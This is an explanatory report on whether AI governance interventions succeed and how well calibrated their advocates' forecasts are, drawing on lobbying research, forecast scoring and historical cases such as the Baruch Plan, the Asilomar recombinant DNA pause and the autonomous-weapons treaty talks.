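# Whether AI governance interventions work as their advocates expect, and how well calibrated the advocates are

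## What it means for an intervention to work, and how predictions are scored

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. An intervention is any deliberate attempt to do this through law, public policy, company rules or public pressure, such as a statute, a pledge that a company signs, a limit on chip exports or a campaign to halt development. People who fear severe harm from advanced AI have pressed for many such measures, each with a stated or implied account of how it would reduce the danger. Whether a measure fails is separate from whether its advocates misjudged how likely it was to fail. If a bill does not pass, a campaigner who gave it a one-in-ten chance of passing may have judged well, while one who thought it nearly certain to pass probably did not.

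The European Union's AI Act shows that passing a law is different from achieving its intended effect. The Act passed in 2024 with requirements that safety advocates had championed in the hope of making AI safer, including transparency duties and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a news feature on the field's tactics, reported that by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken the Act and delay its application. The Act could be counted as a success in 2024 if the measure was passing a law, but it was too early to count it as one if the measure was safer AI systems.

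### The AI safety movement

The AI safety movement has backed many of these measures. It is a loose network of researchers, funders, advocacy groups and company staff who work to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, traces the movement's origins to a 1990s mailing list of techno-optimists called the Extropians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent member of the list as a teenager, at first wanted superhuman AI as fast as possible but later came to expect it to kill everyone. His blog grew into the web forum LessWrong. The movement also has roots in effective altruism, which tries to do the most good using reason and evidence. Effective altruism's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it. (It also funds the employer of the guide's author,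 who discloses this.) After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the movement, and its concerns widened from extinction to include job loss and concentrated power.

The AI safety field is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, up from about 400 in 2022, though one reader replied that the count probably missed dozens of organisations. About 500 of the 1,100 worked outside technical research. Some people who want AI regulated don't belong to the field. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) treats AI safety as one of six political camps in the United States, separate from AI ethics and from "AI populists", who object mainly to who controls the technology.

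Forecasting is part of the AI safety movement's culture, so it is fair to hold members to a forecaster's standard. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, lists forecasting among four mechanisms that spread the community's ideas, along with online community-building, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says the ethnography also records a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warns of intellectual monoculture. If that is right, members' errors may be correlated, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

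They agree on little about strategy, though. For example, they still disagree about Anthropic, which seven former senior OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Its defenders say that only a company at the technology's frontier can do the necessary safety research, set standards that rivals feel pressure to copy, and warn governments credibly. Its critics say it is one more company building the technology it calls dangerous.

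That dispute resumed in the autumn of 2026 over whether AI companies should stop unilaterally. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) described a global pause as the best outcome. The fallback was for safety-minded companies to get ahead of their rivals and use the lead for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Alexander opposed "SURA" (stop unilaterally, raise awareness), the position that such companies must stop and their worried employees must quit whatever rivals do. Alexander argued that SURA would ruin the fallback while making a global pause little or no more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepted that a global pause probably will not happen but expected reasonable versions of SURA to help even the fallback. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposed that a company stop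 on a trial basis and resume training if nobody follows. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, rejected the fallback as, in practice, the familiar argument that the good guys should race ahead.

People divide over regulation along a similar line, though less neatly. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, the physicist Max Tegmark sorted members into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race. He said the racers lean towards voluntary commitments and the others towards binding standards like those for medicines. Several readers objected that they fitted neither group, and by late 2026 the categories fitted even less well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was by then asking for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, while still calling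 a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the proposed regulation but called for a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, complained that sophisticated colleagues worry about over-regulation when the stakes of under-regulation are vastly larger.

Members of the movement also disagree about tactics. The movement has mostly worked from inside companies and governments, and Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that its public campaigning has been badly short of money. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed experts and also found no consensus on what mistakes the movement had made. It is therefore usually wrong to write that "the movement expected" something, and each prediction should be attributed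 to the people who made it.

### Five stages between a proposal and a safer world

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an advocate expects an intervention to produce its effect. In the case for Anthropic, for example, a careful company adopts a strict safety policy, rivals feel pressure and copy it, everyone follows it, and dangerous models become less likely. Advocates hold different theories partly because they see the problem differently. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists their disagreements, including how soon advanced AI will arrive, who will build it and how hard alignment will be.

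Most theories of change for a law or company rule have the same five stages. Suppose a state senator introduces a bill requiring developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, to tell a public agency when a system causes or nearly causes serious harm. The first stage is adoption, in which the legislature passes the bill and the governor signs it. Second, the bill's substance has to survive amendment, whether before the vote or years after it. A reporting duty narrowed to cover only deaths would lose most of its usefulness. Third, the agency has to enforce the duty and companies have to comply. Fourth, companies have to change their behaviour, since a company can file every report on time and still train and release models exactly as before. Fifth, risk has to fall, which might not happen if companies fix the faults they know how to detect while the dangerous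 ones go unnoticed.

The chance that a measure clears all five stages is the product of its chances of clearing each stage, given that it cleared every earlier one. The figures below are invented.

| Stage | Sober estimate | Chance of getting this far | Estimate raised by 0.2 | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 0.2 | 20% | 0.4 | 40% |
| Substance survives amendment | 0.5 | 10% | 0.7 | 28% |
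| Enforced and obeyed | 0.6 | 6% | 0.8 | 22.4% |
| Behaviour changes | 0.5 | 3% | 0.7 | 15.7% |
| Risk falls | 0.4 | 1.2% | 0.6 | 9.4% |

If the sober column is right, someone who holds the raised estimates overstates the chance of full success almost eightfold. Yet those estimates seem moderate, since they give the bill less than an even chance of passing and allow for trouble at every later stage. The adoption estimate contributes most to the overstatement, because adding 0.2 to a probability of 0.2 doubles it, while adding 0.2 to 0.6 raises it by only a third. Political scientists have known a version of this arithmetic since Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied it to US federal programmes in 1973.

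Multiplying the five probabilities can also give too low an estimate if the later ones don't assume that the earlier steps succeeded. A bill that passes intact over heavy lobbying probably has strong backers who will also press for enforcement, so the later steps should be more likely once it has passed. The product also covers only one route to the outcome. A bill that fails may still prompt a company to act voluntarily, or supply the text for a later bill that passes. A low probability of success doesn't settle whether an advocate should try, because even a 1.2% chance of preventing a catastrophe may be well worth pursuing.

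A measure can also change behaviour in a way that increases risk. Under Tegmark's post, a commenter from OpenAI predicted that a ban on developing superintelligence would push the work into secrecy, which the commenter considered terrible for safety.

Evidence gets weaker at each step from passing a bill to reducing the risk of disaster. Anyone can look up whether a legislature passed a bill and compare the final text with the first draft. Fines and filings provide some evidence of enforcement. Outsiders often have to rely on a company's own account of why it changed its practice, and nobody can directly observe a fall in the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

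### Comparable cases, and what would have happened anyway

A careful estimate usually starts from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a group of comparable past cases. If 30 of 200 similar bills became law, the base rate is 15%, and an advocate who expects 60% needs a reason to think this bill is different. The comparison group is called the reference class, and much of the argument is about which one to use. The incident-reporting bill could be compared with all bills in that legislature, with technology bills that industry opposed, or with bills the governor supported, and each class may give a different rate. A narrow class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer cases, so its rate is less reliable. Someone who tries enough classes can usually find one that supports the estimate they want.

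Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intervention. Opponents of AI regulation often argue that its counterfactual impact would be small. When leading AI executives endorsed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg replied that companies already have the incentive to train models safely and face "significant liability" if they do harm (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). If Zuckerberg is right, a safety law could succeed at every visible stage and still change little, because companies would have taken the same precautions without it.

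Elections show how hard it can be to determine what would have happened without an intervention. In the 2026 US midterms, two AI-populist groups targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost. Gage, who reports the result, warns that most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so the effect of the groups' money is difficult to separate from the effect of the swing to Democrats.

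### Scoring a forecaster

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, imagines a market in which half of all stocks rise each month. A person who gives every stock a 50% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated but has no useful knowledge. That person lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

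The Brier score reflects both qualities. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of those squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

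Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, and six of them happen. Each of those six adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and each of the other four adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 2.8, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24.

To see where a score comes from, group the forecasts by the probability stated and split the score into parts:

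Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + outcome uncertainty

Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of that group that came true, averaged over all forecasts. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way. It is subtracted because it improves the score. Outcome uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and it depends only on the events. The last row of the next table adds a forecaster who gives 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 40% to the other five, two of which happen.

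| Forecasts on the same ten events | Miscalibration | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 50% every time | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 80% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The person who said 60% every time knew only the base rate and still beat the confident one. Doing better than the base rate takes knowledge of the particular cases. The table also shows why 0.25 is easy to beat when outcomes are lopsided. If only 5% of bills in some class pass, saying 5% for all of them scores 0.0475, so a lobbyist who scored 0.2 on those bills would have done far better by giving the base rate. Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants scored somewhat better than 0.25, which was a reasonable benchmark for them because about half of the predicted events happened.

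One failed prediction usually cannot show that a person is miscalibrated, because someone who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. A failure after a claim of 99.9% is much stronger evidence. Even ten predictions are often too few to judge by, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% ten times will see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time. Prieto's method puts a 90% credible interval around each observed rate, and the interval narrows as forecasts accumulate. For six successes in ten, it runs from roughly 35% to 80%, so it just about reaches the stated 80%. For 60 in 100, it runs from about 52% to 68%, which clearly indicates overconfidence. These calculations treat the forecasts as independent, but a single election can cause a dozen AI bills to fail together. Ten failed predictions about AI policy in the same year may therefore carry little more information than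 two or three.

Vague expectations cannot be scored. Open Philanthropy's template asks staff for a percentage, a statement that someone can later mark true or false, and a calendar date. "This law will make AI safer" supplies none of these, and neither does a demand. For example, the 2023 open letter that called on AI companies to pause for six months did not include how likely its signatories thought a pause was. Even a precise estimate may be impossible to score directly. Lifland's group estimates that requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Nobody can observe what happens both with and without the waiting period, so the estimate can only be checked indirectly, through the assumptions of the model behind it. Where advocates or opponents gave no probability,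 we can check only whether what they expected happened.

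## How often policy advocacy succeeds

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the most thorough attempt to measure how often lobbying changes policy. It followed 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying the US federal government at the turn of the century. After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of them.

Earlier researchers had often studied famous fights or bills that reached a vote, which left out the many efforts that fail unnoticed. Baumgartner and colleagues instead chose organisations at random from the reports that US lobbyists must file, giving busier organisations a higher chance of selection. A lobbyist from each organisation named the last federal issue they had worked on. The issues ranged from trade with China to payment rates for social workers in nursing homes. Through more than 300 interviews and a search of public documents,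 the researchers identified 2,221 advocates and grouped them into 214 "sides". Each side included everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. About 40% of the advocates were government officials.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Supporters of a significant change usually got most or all of what they wanted, while supporters of a modest change got a small part. For example, campaigners who wanted health insurance to cover hearing tests for infants got 22 grants of about $150,000 each to states.

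The success rate for a single campaign was probably lower than the table suggests. The publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change* reports that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed, but the researchers counted issues, not campaigns, and on 22 of the 98 issues rival sides wanted different changes. On about two-thirds of the issues, lobbying had already started at least two years before the count began.

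Individual bills succeed much less often. Matt Lerner, who in 2020 reviewed the research on lobbying Congress, also examined lobbyists' reports for 2018. They listed several thousand House bills, of which about 100 came to a floor vote that year. A policy can still be adopted without legislation, though. When Congress dropped a provision that would have allowed generic AIDS drugs for Africa, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

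### Money, allies and the status quo

The side with more money won about half the time. Baumgartner and colleagues compared lobbying budgets on 64 issues, and the side that spent more got its way on 52% of them. The side that gave more to election campaigns got its way on 47%. The researchers found a large gap in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues, because most sides included both rich and poor groups and a powerful side tended to provoke powerful opposition. Defenders of existing policy had more resources on seven of the 19 and lost once. Challengers had more on the other twelve, and policy changed on five of those, which is close to the share of all issues on which policy changed within four years.

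Money did make some difference. The researchers modelled what happens when a side moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to its opponents, with other factors held constant. A challenger's chance of at least modest change within two years rose from 17% to 32%, and a defender's chance of success rose from 76% to 94%. After four years the effect was weaker for defenders and no longer detectable for challengers.

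A poor defender of existing policy therefore did far better than a rich challenger. Existing policy tends to survive, which political scientists call status quo bias. One cause is that a proposal has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, while an opponent needs to stop it only once. People who want new AI laws are usually challengers, but they have the easier position of defender when they protect a state law against preemption, a federal rule that would override it.

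The president's position mattered more than money. Significant change came within two years on seven of the twelve issues where the administration pushed for change, and on one of the eighteen where it defended existing policy. Presidents may choose issues on which they expect to win, so their backing probably didn't cause the whole difference. The next president can also reverse a policy change. In 1997 Clinton's Interior Department limited waste sites at mines, and George W. Bush's appointees rescinded the limit after 2001.

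These results don't rule out that money influences policy. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts them with Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's conclusion that organised business groups influence US policy. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues, most of whom worked on the 98-issue study, argue that businesses get their way when nobody opposes them or when their opponents can't contest every issue. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a wealthy group may have won before the period studied.

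### Why studies often find no effect

The sociologist Paul Burstein has spent two decades tallying the results of studies on whether advocacy affects policy. In 2002 he and April Linton reviewed 230 estimated effects from 53 articles. About half were statistically significant, and about a fifth were large enough to matter. In *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy*, Burstein (2020) reviewed tests of 19 theories in 25 major journals and found that the theories' predictions fitted the data just over half the time. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), a later synthesis, covers articles from 68 journals that estimated the effects of both public opinion and advocacy, and most often neither influenced policy.

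A null result can mean that advocacy had no effect or that researchers failed to detect one. In *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (2020), Burstein thought that poor measurement was probably one reason for null results. The 2002 counts support this, since measures of a group's resources alone were associated with an effect on policy 45% of the time, compared with 65% for measures that also covered how the group used them. Another likely reason is that many issues attract hardly any advocacy. In a 2014 book on a random sample of policy proposals, Burstein found so little political activity on most issues that the activity hardly mattered.

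Burstein doubted that status quo bias explains the weak estimates. This is probably consistent with the 98-issue study, because status quo bias lowers the share of proposals that succeed, and advocacy can have a large or small counterfactual impact whatever that share is.

### Estimates of how much lobbying helps

Lerner wanted to know whether altruistic groups could use lobbying, and he attached a probability to each of his conclusions.

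| Lerner's conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Giving policymakers information can shift policy from what it would otherwise have been | 85% |
| Well-resourced groups are in general no more or less likely to succeed than poorer opponents | 80% |
| Dollar for dollar, lobbying against a proposal works better than lobbying for one | 70% |
| Lobbying works better on issues the public is not following | 65% |
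| The balance of lobbying for and against a proposal influences the outcome | 60% |

He later withdrew the fourth conclusion because he had become too unsure of it. The first rests largely on studies of narrow financial benefits. One pair of researchers found that US cities that spent 10% more on lobbying received about 10% more in earmarks, which are funds Congress sets aside for particular projects. Few people organise against a grant to a city, whereas some of the world's richest companies could organise against a rule that binds them. There is less evidence that lobbying can win such a rule.

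For the third conclusion, Lerner drew partly on a study of about 1,400 bills to suspend tariffs, in which spending by opponents had a larger effect than spending by supporters. The 98-issue study gives this only mild support, since more resources added 18 percentage points to a defender's chances and 15 to a challenger's. Opponents' advantage seems to come mostly from starting with much better odds, and less from their spending having a larger effect.

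Lerner then modelled what a programme of altruistic lobbying might achieve. He assumed, with 95% confidence in each range, that lobbying for a policy would cost between $20,000 and $10 million and would raise its chance of enactment by between 0 and 5 percentage points. He used a normal distribution for the change in the chance of enactment, with a midpoint of 2.5 points and a 2.5% chance that lobbying makes enactment less likely. He also allowed a 10% chance that a policy does harm when its backers expected good. The median cost was $879 per year of healthy life saved, but the 95% range ran from less than zero, where the policy does harm, to about $28 million. Lerner considered the assumed 0-to-5-point range conservative, and he advised against taking any estimate of lobbying's effectiveness from the published research.

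Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that researches and launches new charities, has used higher figures. A member of its staff defended an estimate that advocacy would raise one policy's chances from 10% to 17.5%, and thought it generally reasonable to expect increases of 5 to 20 percentage points. The staff member called the 7.5-point increase guesswork. It was based partly on 84 case studies of road safety policy, with a 48% success rate, and 62 of food fortification, with a 47% success rate. The organisation had scaled these rates down. The estimate also drew on the record of LEEP, a charity the organisation had launched, which achieved a policy change within six months. Most of this evidence came from outside the United States.

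The two estimates are closer than they look if they apply to policies with different starting chances. Raising a policy's chance from 10% to 17.5% multiplies its odds (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 1.9. The same multiplier raises a 3% chance to 5.6%, a gain of 2.6 points, which is almost exactly Lerner's midpoint. An increase of 20 points is plausible only for a policy that already has a fair chance.

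### Why success rates do not measure impact

The success rates of 47% and 48% are a weak basis for estimating impact. Animal Ask, which researches strategy for animal-welfare campaigns, searched the academic literature for figures it could use to predict the effect of lobbying. It found 16 papers that estimated a success rate. Fourteen of these were observational studies, and their estimates all clustered around 50%.

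Animal Ask suspected that the cluster near 50% came from counting both sides of each dispute. Suppose 100 proposals each have one supporter and one opponent, and ten become law. Ten supporters and 90 opponents get what they want, so 100 of the 200 lobbyists succeed. If 40 proposals become law, the figure is still 100 of 200. A supporter therefore can't infer the chance of winning from an overall success rate of 50%.

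Even a sound success rate would combine the effect of lobbying with the chance that the policy would have passed anyway. An advocate who backs only bills that already have a 60% chance of passing will win about 60% of the time even if the lobbying has no effect. The same problem affects the supposed advantage of opposing a proposal. As Animal Ask points out, if existing policy was going to survive anyway, even a little lobbying in its defence will appear very effective.

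An experiment can separate the two, but Animal Ask found only one that did. The political scientist Daniel Bergan arranged for an anti-smoking coalition to email 72 New Hampshire legislators about a smoke-free workplace bill and compared them with 71 who received no email. On the vote to pass the bill, 50% of the emailed legislators supported it, compared with 42% of the others. On an earlier vote over whether to shelve it, support for the bill was 62% and 48%. With groups this small, an eight-point gap could easily arise by chance. The experiment also measured individual votes rather than whether the bill passed, and a gain of eight points could decide a close vote but would not pass a bill with 20% support.

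### Whether skilled advocates beat the average

Averages may mislead if good advocates do much better than others. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argued to Lerner that very good advocates seem to win meaningful changes quite regularly, and gave the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, as an example. Lerner agreed that such groups were not wasting their money. It should help that advocates can choose issues where they expect little opposition and can stop spending when a campaign is going badly.

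People usually identify good advocates by their victories, and some victories are luck. Imagine 100 equally skilled groups that each run four campaigns, each with a 20% chance of success. On average, about three of the groups will win at least three of their four campaigns. A funder who met only those three groups would probably conclude that they were unusually skilled.

The funder can't tell talent from luck without a record of every attempt, and such records are scarce. In 2013 the charity evaluator GiveWell looked for research covering a large number of philanthropic efforts to change policy and concluded that none existed. GiveWell's *The track record of policy-oriented philanthropy* lists many claimed successes, few of them easy to check. In a reply, the head of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy pointed to his organisation's three-year study, in which it documented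 400 policy wins and calculated a return of $115 for every dollar. Even a fully verified list of wins can't give a success rate, because it leaves out the failures.

Early results can also make a campaign look less successful than it turns out to be. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation began its campaign against smoking in 1991, and GiveWell found little sign of progress until after 1996, so someone who scored the campaign after four years would have called it a failure. This is a reason to state a deadline with each prediction and to keep tracking results after the deadline passes. But the example is weak evidence that other campaigns without results will eventually succeed.

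### A starting figure

A careful advocate of a new federal rule would start by assuming about a 17% chance of success, because significant change came within two years on that share of the 98 issues. Over four years, the share was 28%. Both figures are probably too high for a campaign that is just beginning, and a few per cent is more realistic for a particular bill.

The government's position should change the estimate most. If the administration is defending existing policy, the estimate should fall to around 5%. If it is pushing for the change, an estimate above 50% is reasonable. In other legislatures, the advocate should count local cases. Animal Ask examined animal-welfare bills in one Australian federal parliament and one state parliament, and found that every bill the government introduced had passed and every other bill had failed.

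Skill and a well-chosen issue might justify doubling the odds of success, which raises the probability from 17% to about 29%. This is roughly the multiplier in the Charity Entrepreneurship estimate, and slightly less than the multiplier in the 98-issue study for a challenger that goes from poor to rich. Justifying a larger increase would require a complete list of the advocate's past campaigns, including failures.

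Lerner's guess of 2.5 percentage points is a sensible starting estimate of how much an advocate adds to a policy's chance of passing. If the policy is already close to passing, 5 or even 10 points could be reasonable. In the 98-issue study, a challenging side's move from poor to rich was associated with a gain of 15 points, and a side had about ten major advocates on average. A single group that claims to add 20 points is therefore claiming a larger effect than the study found for a whole side's move from poor to rich.

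## Earlier campaigns over new technologies

The lobbying studies mostly cover routine policy, so an advocate of AI regulation could fairly object that a campaign to prevent a catastrophe is different. Atomic scientists ran such a campaign in the 1940s, as did molecular biologists in the 1970s, and opponents of autonomous weapons have been running one since the 2010s.

### International control of atomic energy

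The push for international control of nuclear weapons began before anyone had tested one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea's later history. By the end of 1945, scientists had formed groups to campaign for it. In March 1946 a team that included J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the most detailed proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Under the plan, a new UN authority would own all mining and refining of nuclear material, carry out all work with military uses, and supply national power plants with "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a bomb. The United States would hand over its own bombs last.

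The US government adopted a modified version as official policy. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present it, added swift punishment for violators and an end to the Security Council's veto on atomic matters. He also wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs. He told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months and punish violators under their own laws. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The commission closed in 1952. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, with what *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) calls "partial measures"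 against the spread of weapons.

Supporters of international control predicted the danger better than their opponents did. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior US science officials, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, almost five years later. General Leslie Groves, who had run the US bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium, and one US war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The predicted arms race also happened. There were fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

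They were much less accurate about the remedy. The Acheson-Lilienthal team sincerely believed that its plan could work, but the plan relied on a kind of denaturing that is technically impossible. Zaidi and Dafoe also consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to bomb Soviet facilities. Carrying out the plan in stages would have favoured one side, whatever the order. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its only two cards, its research progress and its uranium, before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Stalin had in any case committed himself to building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, and that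 success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or military parity between the two countries.

An advocate of international control of atomic energy in early 1946 could have pointed to a detailed plan, eminent supporters and official US backing. Those are good reasons to expect a domestic law to pass, but none of them made Stalin more likely to agree. The same scientists did better at home. Many of them campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in August 1946. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, they put far more effort into that campaign than into analysing the American plans for international control.

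*Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, concludes that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. This is plausible, but Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case and that one large shock could have changed its outcome.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* describes how a discovery about the enzyme EcoRI made this much easier, and a hazard that had seemed distant became immediate. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write safety guidelines and called for an international meeting.

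Researchers generally observed the pause, and in February 1975 more than 150 scientists, lawyers, journalists and others met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it. Berg noticed that participants acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. One scientist warned that doing nothing would bring a public backlash and legislation. The participants eventually graded experiments by estimated risk, set safeguards for each grade, and agreed that most research should resume.

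The NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976 and made them a condition of its funding. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none. As experiments accumulated without the harm that people had feared, the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, and within a few years it had exempted most experiments.

The organisers therefore got nearly everything they asked for within two years, but it is much harder to say whether they reduced any risk. People sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists foreseeing a danger and averting it, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a case study in which Katja Grace set out to check that story. The claim that the scientists showed foresight and restraint is well supported, but the claim that they averted a danger is not, because the feared accidents also did not happen after the NIH relaxed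 its rules. That relaxation could count as erosion of the safeguards or as a sensible response to evidence. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* also criticises the 1975 approach for equating safety with physical containment, which does not help with organisms that people intend to release.

Conditions for self-restraint in molecular biology were unusually favourable in 1974. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six somewhat AI-like cases in which private actors restrained themselves, including Asilomar. Self-restraint seemed more likely when the field was small, the risks were salient, the government might step in, and respected scientists and gatekeepers gave their support. Molecular biology met all these conditions, and one of its gatekeepers, the NIH, funded much of the research. It also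 faced almost no commercial opposition, since Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that began campaigning in 2013, wants a treaty to keep the use of force under human control. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to ban such weapons by 2026. They repeated the call in August 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some press reports describe 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, which would be much easier to meet.

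At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, states failed to agree even on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The conference was held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and has hosted talks on these weapons for more than ten years. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

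*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft weakened. Its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, but both were gone by 3:30 a.m., after Russian objections. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and to decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

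The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, and tired negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that it was better than nothing. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had settled for talking about the issue for a fourteenth year. The critics are right if the outcome is judged by the campaign's own goal. The expert group that will do the work already had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, so its task has only grown from drafting parts of a text to drafting a whole one.

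Guterres's deadline was a demand rather than a forecast, but the result was predictable. The same two countries had already weakened the expert group's report in September, and either could veto a treaty.

Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions did that after the same forum disappointed them, and won treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Leaving the forum would probably make a treaty on autonomous weapons much more likely, but that treaty would be less likely to bind the countries that lead in developing the weapons.

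### Counting the technologies that people held back

Several researchers have looked for a pattern across many technologies. AI Impacts, a research group, collected cases in which people had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but refrained or hesitated. Its provisional list, posted in the forum thread *What policies have most thoroughly crippled otherwise ...*, included geoengineering, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer), airships and the genetic engineering of humans. By April 2023 the group had finished case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers (Korzekwa 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*). Maas, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compiled a longer list and rated how strong each restraint was and how well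 it would transfer to advanced AI. He described the ratings as subjective.

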